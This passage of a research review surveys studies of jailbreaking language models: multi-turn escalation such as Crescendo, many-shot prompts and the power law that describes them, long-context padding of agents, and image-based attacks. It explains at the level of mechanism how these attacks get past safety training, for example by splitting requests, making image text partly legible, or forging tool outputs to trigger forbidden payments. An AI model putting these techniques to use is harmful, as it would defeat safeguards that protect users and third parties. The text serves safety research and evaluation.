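| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

Under the original settings, Chain of Attack looked more than three times as effective as Crescendo, a well-known form of gradual escalation. With both changes, Crescendo had the higher success rate, and the gap between the best and worst attacks shrank from 57 points to about 18. Requiring agreement can only lower a success rate, so the last two columns may leave out some real successes. The experiment had no single-turn attacks, so it doesn't rule out an advantage for conversations. But anyone who compared GPT-5's single-turn results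 with the first column would have greatly overestimated the effect of conversation.

Judging whether an attack succeeded is especially difficult in conversations. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model may refuse the final request after giving useful information in earlier replies.

The judges used for MultiBreak sometimes disagreed widely. On CoSafe, an older set of attack conversations, the success rate against GPT-5 was 0.6% according to one judge and 51.9% according to the other. When Song and colleagues had people check a sample of replies to their own attacks, the OpenAI judge agreed with the human reviewers on 91.3% of GPT-4.1-mini's replies but only 13.4% of those from a small DeepSeek model. The other judge, a version of Llama Guard, agreed with the reviewers more often on the DeepSeek replies, but it also flagged 60% of the harmless ones. A gap of 10 or 20 points between single-turn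 and multi-turn results therefore means little if the two studies used different judges.

### Removing the earlier turns

Another way to test whether turns matter is to take a conversation that worked and delete part of it. Wei, Lee and Erichson removed the attacker's earliest messages and sent the remaining ones, unchanged, in a new chat, where the model wrote new replies. A judge had scored the original attack *v* at its final turn. If the last *k* messages alone reached a score of *ṽ*ₖ, the researchers defined the effective horizon as

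*H* = the smallest *k* for which *ṽ*ₖ ≥ *v* − ε,

where ε is a small allowed drop in the score. An attack of five messages with an effective horizon of two would work about as well with its first three messages missing.

On average, about half of an attack's messages were enough for it to succeed. The largest sample was 111 successful five-turn attacks by X-Teaming, where the effective horizon averaged 51% of the original length, or between two and three messages. For two-message attacks, the averages imply that the last message alone was enough in 54% of X-Teaming's successes and 64% of those of another attacker, TROJail.

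This is evidence against the idea that a model's defences weaken steadily with every turn. But Wei, Lee and Erichson note that the attacker may have needed the early replies to work out what to ask later, and deleting a message can't undo what the attacker learned from it. Chance may also make the horizons look too short. A model's replies vary from run to run, and a five-message attack has four shorter versions, any of which could succeed by luck. Even so, the average attack needed more than one message, so some of the conversation usually mattered.

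Other experiments also suggest that attackers often don't need a long conversation. In *PsychJail* (2026), a trained attacker allowed up to five turns usually succeeded on the first. Its average successful turn was between 1.20 and 1.37 on the four models tested. However, its training rewarded early success, which discouraged slower approaches that might also have worked. *David vs. Goliath* (2026) trained one AI agent to attack another and compared a version limited to one message with a version allowed three. On the hardest tasks, success rates peaked at 73.1% with one message and 77.4% with three. The single-message attacker could write longer messages but settled on short ones.

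People can also turn a successful conversation into one prompt. *M2S* (2025) did this with conversations by human attackers, aiming to keep the attacks effective while running them with fewer resources. Such a prompt can include everything the attacker learned over many turns. It can therefore show that the attack fits into one message, but not that someone would have found it without the conversation.

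The largest recent test of attacks with and without their earlier messages involves payments. In *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) collected 4,371 attacks from a public contest in which people tried to make an AI agent at a simulated bank send money to forbidden recipients. Uchibeke, whose company develops checks on such payments, replayed the attacks on 14 current models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, giving each model either the attacker's last message alone or the full series. When the rules allowed payments only to approved recipients and no outside software checked the payments, the models made 10 forbidden payments in about 39,000 runs with the last message alone and 130 in about 37,500 runs with the full series.

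Most of this thirteenfold difference came from a single category of attack, which accounted for 112 of the 130 payments. In nearly all of these 112 cases, the attacker's messages included a forged result, made to look like output from the agent's own checking tool, to make a recipient look approved. The forgeries came from only eight contest sessions. Outside this category, last messages alone led to 9 forbidden payments and full conversations led to 18. Uchibeke warns against generalising from these results to multi-turn attacks as a whole. Deleting the earlier messages can also delete the forgery, so this test, unlike the one by Broomfield and colleagues, changes the content of the attack as well as the number of turns.

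### Inside the model during an escalating conversation

The number of turns may matter less than it seems, which leaves open why gradual escalation defeats defences that stop single prompts. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) looked for an explanation in the activations of Llama 3 8B. They compared the ordinary model with a version trained using circuit breakers, a defence that changes the activations produced by harmful text so that the model can't continue the text normally.

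The hardening carried over poorly to multi-turn attacks. Its developers had reported that unfamiliar single-turn attacks succeeded against the hardened model only 3.8% of the time on average. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' tests, automated Crescendo attacks succeeded 54.2% of the time against the hardened model and 64.2% against the ordinary one. These attacks could use up to ten turns and go back to change a message up to ten times, so the extra chances probably explain part of the difference between 3.8% and 54.2%. They can't explain why hardening helped so little against Crescendo, because the attack and its limits were the same for both models.

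To see how the models represented these conversations, the team trained a classifier to separate the activations of harmful replies from those of harmless ones, using only single-turn examples. It was over 99% accurate on new single-turn examples. The team then took five successful Crescendo conversations they had written by hand. They gave each model the same final, harmful reply several times, including more of the preceding conversation each time, and measured how much of the reply the classifier labelled harmful.

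The share labelled harmful tended to fall as the models saw more of the conversation, usually most sharply when the researchers added the first earlier exchange. It rose considerably when they replaced the conversation with a direct request for the same harmful content. So the models represented identical text as more benign when it came at the end of an escalating conversation. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest this may happen because no message in the conversation is explicitly harmful, so the model never enters the state that would trigger a refusal. This would also explain why the hardening failed, since its training examples were harmful replies to single prompts.

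The text's benign appearance seems to depend more on the wording of the whole exchange than on its division into turns. When the researchers pasted the whole conversation into one user message, the classifier's results were almost the same, and the attack generally still worked. Hiding the model's earlier replies made the final reply look more harmful in some conversations but had little effect in others. A live attacker still needs the turns in practice, because the earlier replies must exist before anyone can paste them.

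The study also examined only five conversations and one model in two versions, and the classifier may have picked up some difference between single prompts and conversations other than harmfulness. The researchers supplied the harmful reply themselves, so they measured how the model represents such a reply rather than what caused it to write one.

In a later study, *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, Husieva and Alvarez (2026) tested three kinds of multi-turn attack on three small open models. They compared activations in attack conversations with those in harmless ones, measuring at the end of the user's messages instead of in the model's reply. The two became easier to tell apart as the conversations went on. But the activation pattern that separated them was only weakly related to the one that separated successful attacks from failed ones, which the researchers used as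 a stand-in for refusal.

These findings fit the earlier evidence that a model can recognise harm without refusing. They are also compatible with Bullwinkel and colleagues' results, because a classifier trained on single prompts could miss a signal that takes a different form in conversations. But the later messages in an attack may be more openly harmful, which would make them easier to detect in any format. Husieva and Alvarez also did not alter the activations to test whether they cause refusals. When the conversation was turned into a single message, Bullwinkel and colleagues saw almost no change, while Husieva and Alvarez found that harmful and harmless conversations generally became harder to tell apart.

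## Experiments on long prompts filled with examples

In many-shot jailbreaking, an attacker writes a single message containing dozens or hundreds of made-up exchanges with a compliant assistant, instead of holding a long conversation with the model. The message is text, so it differs from the prompts in a single-turn corpus mainly in its length.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

The attack exploits in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. A model that sees a list of English words with their French translations will usually translate the next English word too, even without instructions. This involves no further training, and the effect ends with the prompt. In-context learning also helps with summaries, arithmetic and reasoning, so weakening it to stop the attack would make the model less useful.

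In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues tested prompts with up to 256 invented exchanges, mostly on Anthropic's Claude 2.0. Some prompts ended with a request for help with something harmful, such as weapons or disinformation. Others ended with a yes-or-no question about traits such as psychopathy, or with a harmless question that a jailbroken model would answer with an insult.

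Claude 2.0's safety training held against prompts with five harmful examples but consistently failed against prompts with 256. According to Live Science's *'Jailbreaking' AI services like ChatGPT and Claude 3 Opus is much easier*, the success rate at 256 examples was nearly 70% for discrimination, 75% for deception, 55% for regulated content such as drugs and gambling, and 40% for violent or hateful replies. The longest prompts had nearly 70,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes), and the rate of harmful replies was still rising at that length.

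The team also put the personality questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. About 128 examples were enough to make every model give the harmful answers. The evidence from other companies' models is still weaker than that on Claude, because answering "yes" to a question about psychopathy is a much milder failure than explaining how to build a weapon.

The examples didn't have to match the final request, as long as they were varied. Examples about discrimination alone failed to produce deceptive answers, but a mixture of examples from every category except deception worked about as well as examples of deception did.

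### The power law

Success rates can't show an attack getting stronger while it still fails every time. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured the probability that a model assigned to a particular harmful reply. They expressed it as a negative log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the probability with its sign reversed. It is 0 for a reply that is certain and grows as the reply becomes less likely. Averaged over many requests, it followed a power law:

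*L*(*n*) = *C* × *n*^(−α) + *K*

- *L*(*n*) is the average negative log-likelihood of the harmful reply after *n* examples, so a lower value means a more effective attack.
- *C* sets the starting level of the curve. A higher *C* means that the harmful reply is less likely when the prompt has few examples.
- The exponent α sets how quickly *L* falls as the attacker adds examples.
- *K* is a floor that *L* approaches but never goes below.

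If *K* is 0, the curve is a straight line on a graph where both axes are logarithmic. *C* then sets the line's height and α its steepness, so researchers call them the intercept and the slope.

Correct answers to six sets of harmless questions, including trivia, logic and common sense, became more likely with more examples, following the same kind of power law as the attack. This suggests that the attack works through ordinary in-context learning, although different mechanisms can produce curves of the same shape. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family learned faster from examples on many tasks, so they needed fewer examples to reach a given chance of a harmful reply.

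### What safety training changed

Anil and colleagues then measured how the curve changed during the two usual stages of safety training, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Both stages mostly raised the curve's starting level and did not reduce its exponent. The models became less likely to give a harmful reply to a short prompt, but additional examples weakened their resistance as quickly as before.

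Training on the attack itself gave much the same result. The team fine-tuned models on harmless replies to attacks with up to ten examples, then tested them on attacks with up to 30. The starting level rose again, and the exponent hardly changed. The pattern was the same in a separate reinforcement learning experiment, even in runs where attacks made up as much as half of the training prompts.

Some invented numbers show why the exponent matters so much. With no floor, the number of examples needed to bring the negative log-likelihood down to a target level *T* is

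*n* = (*C*/*T*)^(1/α).

Suppose that α is 0.5, *C* is 10 and the attacker needs to reach a level of 1, which corresponds to a probability of about 37%. The attack then takes 10² = 100 examples. If safety training doubles the starting level *C* to 20, the attack takes 20² = 400 examples, four times as many. This would protect a model that can only accept 200 examples, until the developer released a version that accepted prompts long enough for 400.

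If training instead left *C* at 10 and halved the exponent to 0.25, the attack would need 10,000 examples. With an exponent of 0, longer prompts would not make the attack more effective. A high enough floor, *K*, would also block the attack, but the researchers saw no significant change in *K* during training.

An attacker can also lower the starting level. Combining many-shot prompts with another kind of text jailbreak made harmful replies more likely at every prompt length tested. In the invented example, a second jailbreak that cut *C* from 20 to 10 would cancel the whole benefit of the safety training.

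The power law is a description of the data, and other curves fit about as well. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived one from Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities in the light of evidence. Each example counts as evidence about which behaviour the prompt calls for, much as each sentence of a prompt does in Wolf and colleagues' argument about the limits of alignment. In a simple version with two behaviours, the odds of the harmful one after *n* examples are

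starting odds × *r*^(*kn*),

where *r* is how many times likelier each example is under the harmful behaviour than under the safe one, and *k* is how strongly the model responds to one example. The researchers fitted their curve to Llama 3.1 8B before and after its instruction training. That training lowered the starting probability of harmful behaviour but didn't prevent many-shot jailbreaking.

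Both formulas therefore imply that ordinary safety training delays the attack, but they can predict very different delays. If each example doubled the odds, the attacker would need only about ten more examples to offset training that made the harmful behaviour a thousand times less likely at the start. Across seven models, the average error was 0.163 for the Bayesian curve and 0.168 for the power law, and most differences between the curves were not statistically significant. The fits can't establish which formula is more accurate for prompts much longer than those tested.

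### Changing the prompt before the model reads it

A developer can also change the prompt instead of the model. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a shorter account of the research, reports more success with methods that classify and modify the prompt before the model reads it. One of these methods cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%.

One method added a warning about jailbreaks before and after the incoming prompt. The test used 205 examples and requests from the deception category. Another method, which put examples of refusals before the prompt, only reduced the attack's success rate to 54%.

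The 2% figure comes from testing one category of request with an attack that was not adapted to the warning. Anil and colleagues didn't test whether the warnings made the model worse at ordinary long tasks. Anthropic said it was watching for variations of the attack that might evade detection. The result is also weak evidence about whether safety training carries over to long prompts, because the warning supplied protection that the training had failed to provide.

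Companies that host a model can also remove its role markers from anything a user sends, so an attacker has to imitate a conversation in some other way. On Claude 2.0, changing the format of the invented exchanges shifted the curve's starting level but not its slope, and seemed to make the attack more effective.

*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) reports better results on Llama 3.1 8B. When attacks used imitation markers, the model answered almost none of the harmful questions, but it still produced insults in more than half of the insult tests. The researchers suspect that this small model failed to recognise some of the imitations as a conversation. A more capable model might recognise them and be easier to attack.

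### Fine-tuning and reasoning as defences

Ackerman and Panickssery mainly wanted to find out whether better training data could flatten the curve. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 examples. Some were attacks that contained 8 to 65 invented exchanges and ended in a proper reply. Others were ordinary conversations and number puzzles that require in-context learning. Half the attacks used fake role markers.

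After this training, extra examples no longer made the harmful reply more likely on three of the four test sets. With the longest attacks tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged 21% to 44% of the replies to harmful questions inappropriate before the training, depending on the test set, and 1% to 4% after it. For insults, the share fell from 96% to 0%.

The training did little damage elsewhere. After training, the model refused fewer harmless requests that looked harmful, and it did just as well on a task it could learn only from examples. However, judges who compared replies in long, harmless conversations side by side preferred the original model's.

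These results contradict the earlier finding that fine-tuning doesn't change the slope. Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference to the imitation markers in their training data, without which the benefits didn't extend beyond the training set. Attack length may also have mattered, because Ackerman and Panickssery's test prompts contained no more invented exchanges than their longest training prompts, while Anil and colleagues tested attacks up to three times as long as those in training. The newer experiment shows that a model can learn to resist many-shot attacks no longer than those in its training, even when the questions are new, but it doesn't show that this resistance extends to longer attacks.

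On the test set where a slight slope remained, the researchers estimated that jailbreaks would return at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. An attacker could send a prompt that long, because although the researchers gave the model's limit as 8,192 tokens, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, ran Llama 3.1 models on prompts of up to 128,000 tokens.

Meta had already tried similar training on its released Llama 3 models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that fine-tuning on safe replies to prompts with unsafe examples neutralised attacks with up to 256 examples. This is hard to reconcile with Ackerman and Panickssery's results before their own fine-tuning, when Meta's safety-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B still gave harmful answers with 48 examples or fewer. The two tests may have used different questions, model sizes or standards for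 a harmful reply.

Giving a model more time to reason may help it resist an attack, even without training on that attack. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) tested o1-preview and o1-mini, two early models that write out reasoning before they answer. In one set of tests, the prompts contained examples that encouraged wrong answers to mathematics problems. Longer attacks succeeded more often, but at any given length, the success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer.

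On harmful requests, many-shot attacks succeeded less than 5% of the time. The rate reached 25% when the researchers reworded the requests, and extra reasoning did not clearly help. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity in the reworded requests, many of which had answers that did not plainly break the rules. Reasoning can't supply a rule where the developer's policy is unclear, though it can help a model apply a clear rule to an unfamiliar kind of prompt.

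### Long text without harmful examples

Many-shot prompts are long and full of harmful examples, so either property could cause the failures. Kim and colleagues tried to separate the two effects in Llama and Qwen models. They filled prompts with harmful exchanges, harmless exchanges, ordinary prose or meaningless text, then added one of 50 requests that the models refused when asked directly.

On the Llama models, harmless exchanges worked at least as well as harmful ones, and meaningless text worked about as well or better. The researchers also built sets of 128, 512 and 2,048 exchanges that each filled 128,000 tokens. The success rate depended mainly on prompt length and much less on the number of exchanges.

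In Kim and colleagues' tests, attack success typically peaked at around 500 to 1,000 tokens, fell, and rose again near the longest input the model could accept. A power law can't describe this curve, but Anil and colleagues fitted theirs to the probability of a particular reply, whereas Kim and colleagues measured successful attacks.

Every prompt in these comparisons also contained an instruction that encouraged the model to behave badly, so the comparisons don't show that length alone defeats safety training. When the instruction was safe, the models mostly resisted until the prompt approached their maximum length. At most lengths, then, the experiment shows that filler can make another jailbreak more effective.

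Comparing Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction training is more informative about carry-over. Before training, the model was vulnerable to harmful examples and resisted harmless ones; afterward, it resisted harmful examples better but was more vulnerable to harmless ones. Training seems to have taught the model to resist prompts full of harmful exchanges without making it safer on long prompts in general. A filter that looks for harmful examples would also miss prompts filled with harmless ones.

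The effect of length also varies by model. *LongSafety* (2025), a benchmark for safety with long documents, varied the amount of text that accompanied 200 requests. Llama 3.1 models became steadily less safe as the text grew. For the other models, the paper suggests that how closely the text related to the subject of the request mattered more than its length.

### Newer models and long documents

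Models from late 2025 do much better when a harmful request is stated openly inside a long document. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) placed 100 AdvBench requests in the text of books and asked 15 models to act on the inserted information. On average, the models fulfilled 0% of the requests with no surrounding text, 4% with 16,000 tokens of it and 5% with 64,000.

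The researchers also split each request into incomplete pieces and scattered them through the book, so the model had to work out the full request. The table gives the share of requests that each model did not fulfil. The figures for split requests are averages over three ways of splitting them.

| Model | Stated openly, no book text | Stated openly, 64,000 tokens | Split, no book text | Split, 64,000 tokens |
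|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 85% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 81% | 52% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 100% | 98% | 91% | 40% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 96% | 35% | 15% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 55% | 27% | 6% |

For most of these models, adding 64,000 tokens of unrelated book text barely changed how they handled an openly stated request, which is good evidence that refusals don't generally weaken as prompts get longer. Gemini 3 Flash is a clear exception. Splitting the request weakened refusals far more, even without the book text, and adding the text usually weakened them further.

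The models could usually understand the split requests. When Fu and colleagues split harmless requests in the same way, gpt-oss-20b worked out at least 95% of them at every length. At 64,000 tokens, with the requests split in the most difficult way, it worked out all of the harmless ones but avoided fulfilling only 40% of the harmful ones. More reasoning narrowed this gap but did not close it. At the same length, the larger gpt-oss-120b avoided fulfilling 12% of the split requests at its lowest reasoning setting and 63% at its highest.

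The scores probably make the models look somewhat safer than they are. A reply counted as unsafe only if the judge gave it the highest score for harm, so partly helpful answers and failures to find the request counted as safe. In the control test with harmless requests stated openly, gpt-oss-20b handled 95% correctly without book text but only 75% with 64,000 tokens of it, so some of its apparent safety at that length may have been due to confusion.

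None of these prompts contained invented examples of a compliant assistant. A model that refuses an undisguised request in the middle of a novel could still comply after hundreds of such examples, so the results provide little evidence about how GPT-5.2 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 would respond to many-shot jailbreaking.

### Agents with long histories

Agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks, can build up very long histories of messages and results. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) tested whether text of this length affects refusals. They gave four agents tasks from AgentHarm and padded them with as many as 200,000 tokens. In most tests, the padding was random tokens placed after the task.

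Padding the prompt to 200,000 tokens raised GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate on harmful tasks from about 5% to nearly 40%. Padding lowered Grok 4 Fast's rate, which started at about 80%, but the paper is inconsistent about the final rate, giving about 10% in the summary and half the original rate in the results. GPT-5 refused most harmful tasks at every length tested. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused slightly less often with moderate padding, then more often as it approached its context limit.

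A lower refusal rate did not always mean more harm, because long padding also made some agents much less capable. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%, and Grok 4 Fast's fell to zero. Such an agent may fail to complete a harmful task even when it doesn't refuse. Hadeliya and colleagues also suspect that something other than safety training caused some of the additional refusals. A few refusals came only after the agent had started work, when it might already have done some harm.

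Random tokens are a poor imitation of an agent's real history, which is mostly readable text and comes before the latest request. GPT-4.1-nano performed better when the padding was readable text than when it was random tokens, and both it and Grok 4 Fast lost ability more slowly when the padding came before the task. The experiment shows that refusals can change unpredictably in very long inputs, but they may change less in ordinary use of an agent.

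## Experiments on images

A vision-language model accepts pictures as well as text and replies in text. Attackers can put part of a harmful request into a picture, as written words or as a scene, in a form that a person would also understand. This tests whether the model refuses a familiar request in a new form. Attackers can also alter a picture's pixel values numerically to change the model's behaviour, although a person sees only an ordinary photograph or meaningless noise. The altered picture has no harmful meaning to recognise, so this attack tests whether the model still refuses when the picture interferes with its internal activity.

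### How a vision-language model reads a picture

In the most common design, a picture passes through two networks before it reaches the language model. A vision encoder turns the picture into vectors, which are lists of numbers describing its parts. A smaller network, the connector, then converts these into vectors of the kind that the language model uses for words. The language model reads a single sequence,

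*v*₁, *v*₂, …, *v*ₘ, *t*₁, *t*₂, …, *t*ₙ,

where each *v* comes from the picture and each *t* from the typed message. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Uncontrolled Variable*, report that the open model Qwen3-VL-8B uses 64 vectors for a picture 256 pixels square and 2,304 for one 1,536 pixels square. That works out at one vector for every block of 32 by 32 pixels.

Each *t* comes from a fixed table with one entry for every token in the model's vocabulary, but a picture's vectors can take almost any value. Text-only safety training therefore doesn't cover most of the inputs that pictures can produce. Developers also often attach the encoder and connector to a language model that has already learned to refuse, then train the combination mainly to describe pictures and answer questions about them. D'Incà and colleagues note that such models typically inherit their safety from the language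 model and get little safety training on images.

This might not matter if the connector produced the same vectors for a picture as for an equivalent sentence, but in practice they differ. *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (2025) compared several open models and found that those with a wider gap between image and text vectors were more likely to answer harmful prompts. The gap arose in pretraining and persisted through fine-tuning. The finding is a correlation across models that may differ in other ways, but it fits the earlier evidence that refusals carry over to images when the internal representations match.

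### The same instructions as text and as images

In their study of linked formats, which also compared single messages with conversations, Broomfield and colleagues gave six models 500 harmful instructions, first as plain text and then with part of the text shown in one or more pictures. They ran every version three times. The table gives the success rates for the simplest image versions, which had no coloured backgrounds or disguised wording.

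| Model | Plain text | One image | Several images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1% | 10% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1% | 0% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 13% | 37% |
| GPT-4o mini | 9% | 3% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 3% | 72% | 30% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2% | 23% | 26% |

No model complied with more than 10% of the instructions in plain text, and Gemini 1.5 Flash was among the safest on that test. With one image, it was by far the least safe. GPT-4o mini was safer with these images than with text, but a version of the attack that also disguised the wording succeeded against it 46% of the time. Results in one image format did not reliably predict results in another, even for the same model.

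Low success rates with images do not always mean that safety training carried over. When the instructions were in Welsh or Tamil, the models properly understood 44.82% of the typed versions but only 2.83% of those in images, so most of these image attacks had little chance of working. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 69.44% of harmless instructions in the image formats, which suggests that it was partly reacting to the unusual format.

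All six models date from 2024 or earlier. *Text2VLM* (2025) converted text-only safety datasets into images of text and again found that open models refused considerably less often than they did with plain text. These models also had trouble reading the images, and the paper suggests that training the vision and language components separately is a likely cause of both problems.

### Newer models

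Models from 2026 still show the gap. *MMAligner* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 972 requests, each in a text version and a version with text and an image. GPT-5.4-mini refused 83% of the harmful requests as text and 57% with an image. Gemini 3 Flash refused 69% and 47%. For four open models, the refusal rate was 26 to 41 percentage points lower with an image.

Adding a picture could have made the requests vaguer, so that the models misunderstood what the user wanted. Zhang, Li and colleagues checked this in two ways. Two AI judges found that the requests in at least 97% of the harmful pairs had the same intent. A judge also examined the open models' replies to the image requests they had not refused. On average, 92% of these replies at least partly addressed the harmful request, so the models had mostly understood what they were answering.

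Results are less consistent in comparisons with disguised text. In *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) tested several image jailbreaks alongside text jailbreaks that used the same idea. The table covers requests that were in code, implied by context or hidden in puzzles, and gives the share of HarmBench requests for which at least one of several attempts succeeded.

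| Model | Code: text | Code: image | Context: text | Context: image | Puzzle: text | Puzzle: image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.7% | 40.9% | 8.1% | 4.1% | 39.6% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 8.2% | 16.9% | 11.5% | 24.5% | 13.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.3% | 97.5% | 58.8% | 52.0% | 67.9% | 52.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.1% | 14.5% | 19.0% | 45.6% | – | 6.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 86.8% | 86.2% | 29.5% | 35.6% | 51.6% | 29.6% |

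Azulay and colleagues conclude that safety training on text does not automatically generalise to images. Their strongest evidence is that Claude Haiku 4.5 was nearly four times as vulnerable to code in images as to code in text. But the image version of an attack worked better than the text version in only 5 of the table's 14 comparisons. Puzzles worked better as text on every model that had results for both versions, partly because models misunderstood the pictures more often. The researchers warn that image attacks could become more effective as models get better at interpreting images.

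These results are compatible with the larger gaps in the other studies, because the text versions here were jailbreaks too. A disguised request is already unlike most safety training data, so turning it into a picture may not make it much more effective. The text and image versions of the context attacks are also only loosely equivalent, since a written description and a picture of a scene give the model different clues.

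### Legibility and other details of the picture

Putting a harmful request in an image may weaken refusals only when the text is hard to read. In *Hard to Read, Easy to Jailbreak*, Song, Han and colleagues (2026) put 770 harmful requests into a role-play jailbreak and showed them to ten models as text and as images of varying clarity. The models handled sharp images about as safely as text, and attacks using illegible images failed because the models could not read the request. Attacks succeeded much more often at intermediate levels of clarity. Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied with none of the text versions but with 43% of the images at its most vulnerable level of clarity, where it could still transcribe about 89% of the words correctly. GPT-4.1's compliance rate rose from 13% to 33%.

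The researchers report the clarity level at which each model failed most often, so these are worst-case results. They are still relevant because an attacker can also try several levels.

Song, Han and colleagues suggest that deciphering the text takes up capacity that the model would otherwise use to judge the request. As evidence, they trained classifiers on a model's activations for harmful and harmless text, then applied them to images. The classifiers detected harm in sharp images in the early layers, but in hard-to-read images only in later layers. This delay doesn't show that the model ran out of capacity. It could weaken refusals for another reason, such as the signal appearing after the layers where refusals begin.

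Other properties of the picture matter too, and researchers find them hard to separate. In *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026) kept the harmful instruction the same and changed the image. On most of the five main models, a plain harmful request rarely succeeded, either alone or with an unrelated harmless picture. Published attack images raised the success rate substantially, so something about those images mattered beyond the presence of a picture.

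The team could trace only one difference to a single measured property. On Qwen3-VL-8B, replacing scenes related to the request with unrelated ones lowered the success rate by about 12 percentage points. On Google's Gemma 3 4B, a difference in the padding and borders of otherwise similar images was associated with a 19-point gap. That gap came from a single run per request, but it is a reason for caution when comparing image benchmarks, because two research groups could implement the same attack and get quite different results depending on how they laid out the picture.

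A blank picture can even make a model more cautious. Zhang, Feng and colleagues attached a plain white image to 100 harmless but harmful-sounding requests about deception or harassment. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 12% of them without the image and 63% with it. GPT-4o mini's refusal rate rose from 12% to 46%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's hardly changed. On requests with no sensitive content, the image made almost no difference to three of the four commercial models. It also lowered the success rate of borderline harmful requests by 5 to 18 percentage points.

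Telling the models to ignore the picture reduced the effect only slightly in the three models that showed it. Three open models showed no effect, but it was large in Qwen3-VL-8B, which the researchers ran without any outside filter. This fits D'Incà and colleagues' finding that adding any image can move a model's activations towards refusal, though Zhang, Feng and colleagues did not examine the models' internals.

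A tester who compares typed requests with image requests therefore needs a third condition, the typed request with an irrelevant picture. Without it, the tester could miss a model's failure to recognise what a picture shows, because attaching any picture may make the model more cautious. The same problem affects tests of instructions planted by third parties. In one comparison, *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* (2026) found that models carried out 71% of the instructions planted in text and 1% of those in page images, and that poor reading of the images did not fully explain the difference.

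### Numerically altered pictures

By 2023, researchers had shown that they could alter a picture to make an open vision-language model produce harmful text. One picture could work for many requests. Making such a picture usually requires access to the model's internal workings, which the public has for open models but not for products such as ChatGPT. The risk to closed products therefore depended largely on whether a picture made with an open model would also work on them. Text attacks made with open models had worked on closed ones, and pictures altered to fool one image classifier had long fooled others.

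Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, used more than 40 open models to test whether images altered to jailbreak one model also work on others. Every image worked on the model used to make it, but almost none worked on any other model, even one with the same vision encoder or language model. The team then made images that worked on eight models at once, and these also failed on every model outside the group.

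A picture altered to attack one model worked on another only when the two were nearly identical. When the models had identical components and differed only in the amount of training data, the picture raised the second model's score for harmful and useful answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the original model. Pictures made with eight very similar models came close to the maximum score on a ninth, but an attacker rarely has eight near-copies of a commercial product. Schaeffer and colleagues stress that their failure to find transferable pictures does not prove that none exist.

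The study also gives more direct evidence about carry-over, because only some of its language models had safety training. The altered pictures always broke both kinds in the end, and this took a similar amount of computation for each. Text safety training therefore gave no measurable protection to a model whose internal workings the attacker could use. Other models resisted the pictures whether or not they had safety training, so their resistance seems to have come from other differences between the models.

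Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, offer an explanation. They imagine two networks that give identical outputs for every input but store information in different internal coordinates. A change to the shared input affects both networks equally. A change to the internal representation of one network may mean nothing in the other. If the second network's coordinates are a rotation of the first's, the most damaging internal change for the first keeps only a fraction

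*R* = cos θ

of its effect on the second, where θ is the angle between the direction that the first network is sensitive to and the same direction after the rotation. For a random rotation in *H* dimensions, *R* averages zero and typically differs from it by about 1/√*H*. With 4,096 dimensions, that is about 1.6%, and the change is as likely to help the second network as to harm it.

Different models read the same text, but Gupta and colleagues argue that a picture acts more like a change inside the model, because each model's connector translates it in its own way. In their tests, text jailbreaks made with two vision-language models often worked on 14 others, with success rates between 0% and 100%. Different models' representations of the same pictures were dissimilar just after the connector. When the researchers bypassed the connectors and attacked the language models directly through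 the image vectors, the attacks transferred.

Real models differ by more than a rotation, and these experiments covered only models with a separate connector. The explanation also implies that the protection could fade if models represent pictures more similarly as they grow, because pictures made with one model may then work on others.

Later work has found that some jailbreak images transfer between models. *Seeing No Evil* (2026) made such images with the open model Qwen-VL and reports average success rates of 17% on GPT-4o, 30% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 35% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. The rates varied widely between sets of requests, from 11% to 59% on Gemini. An older method averaged between 6% and 12% on the same three models, so attacks have improved, but all three models are far from current.

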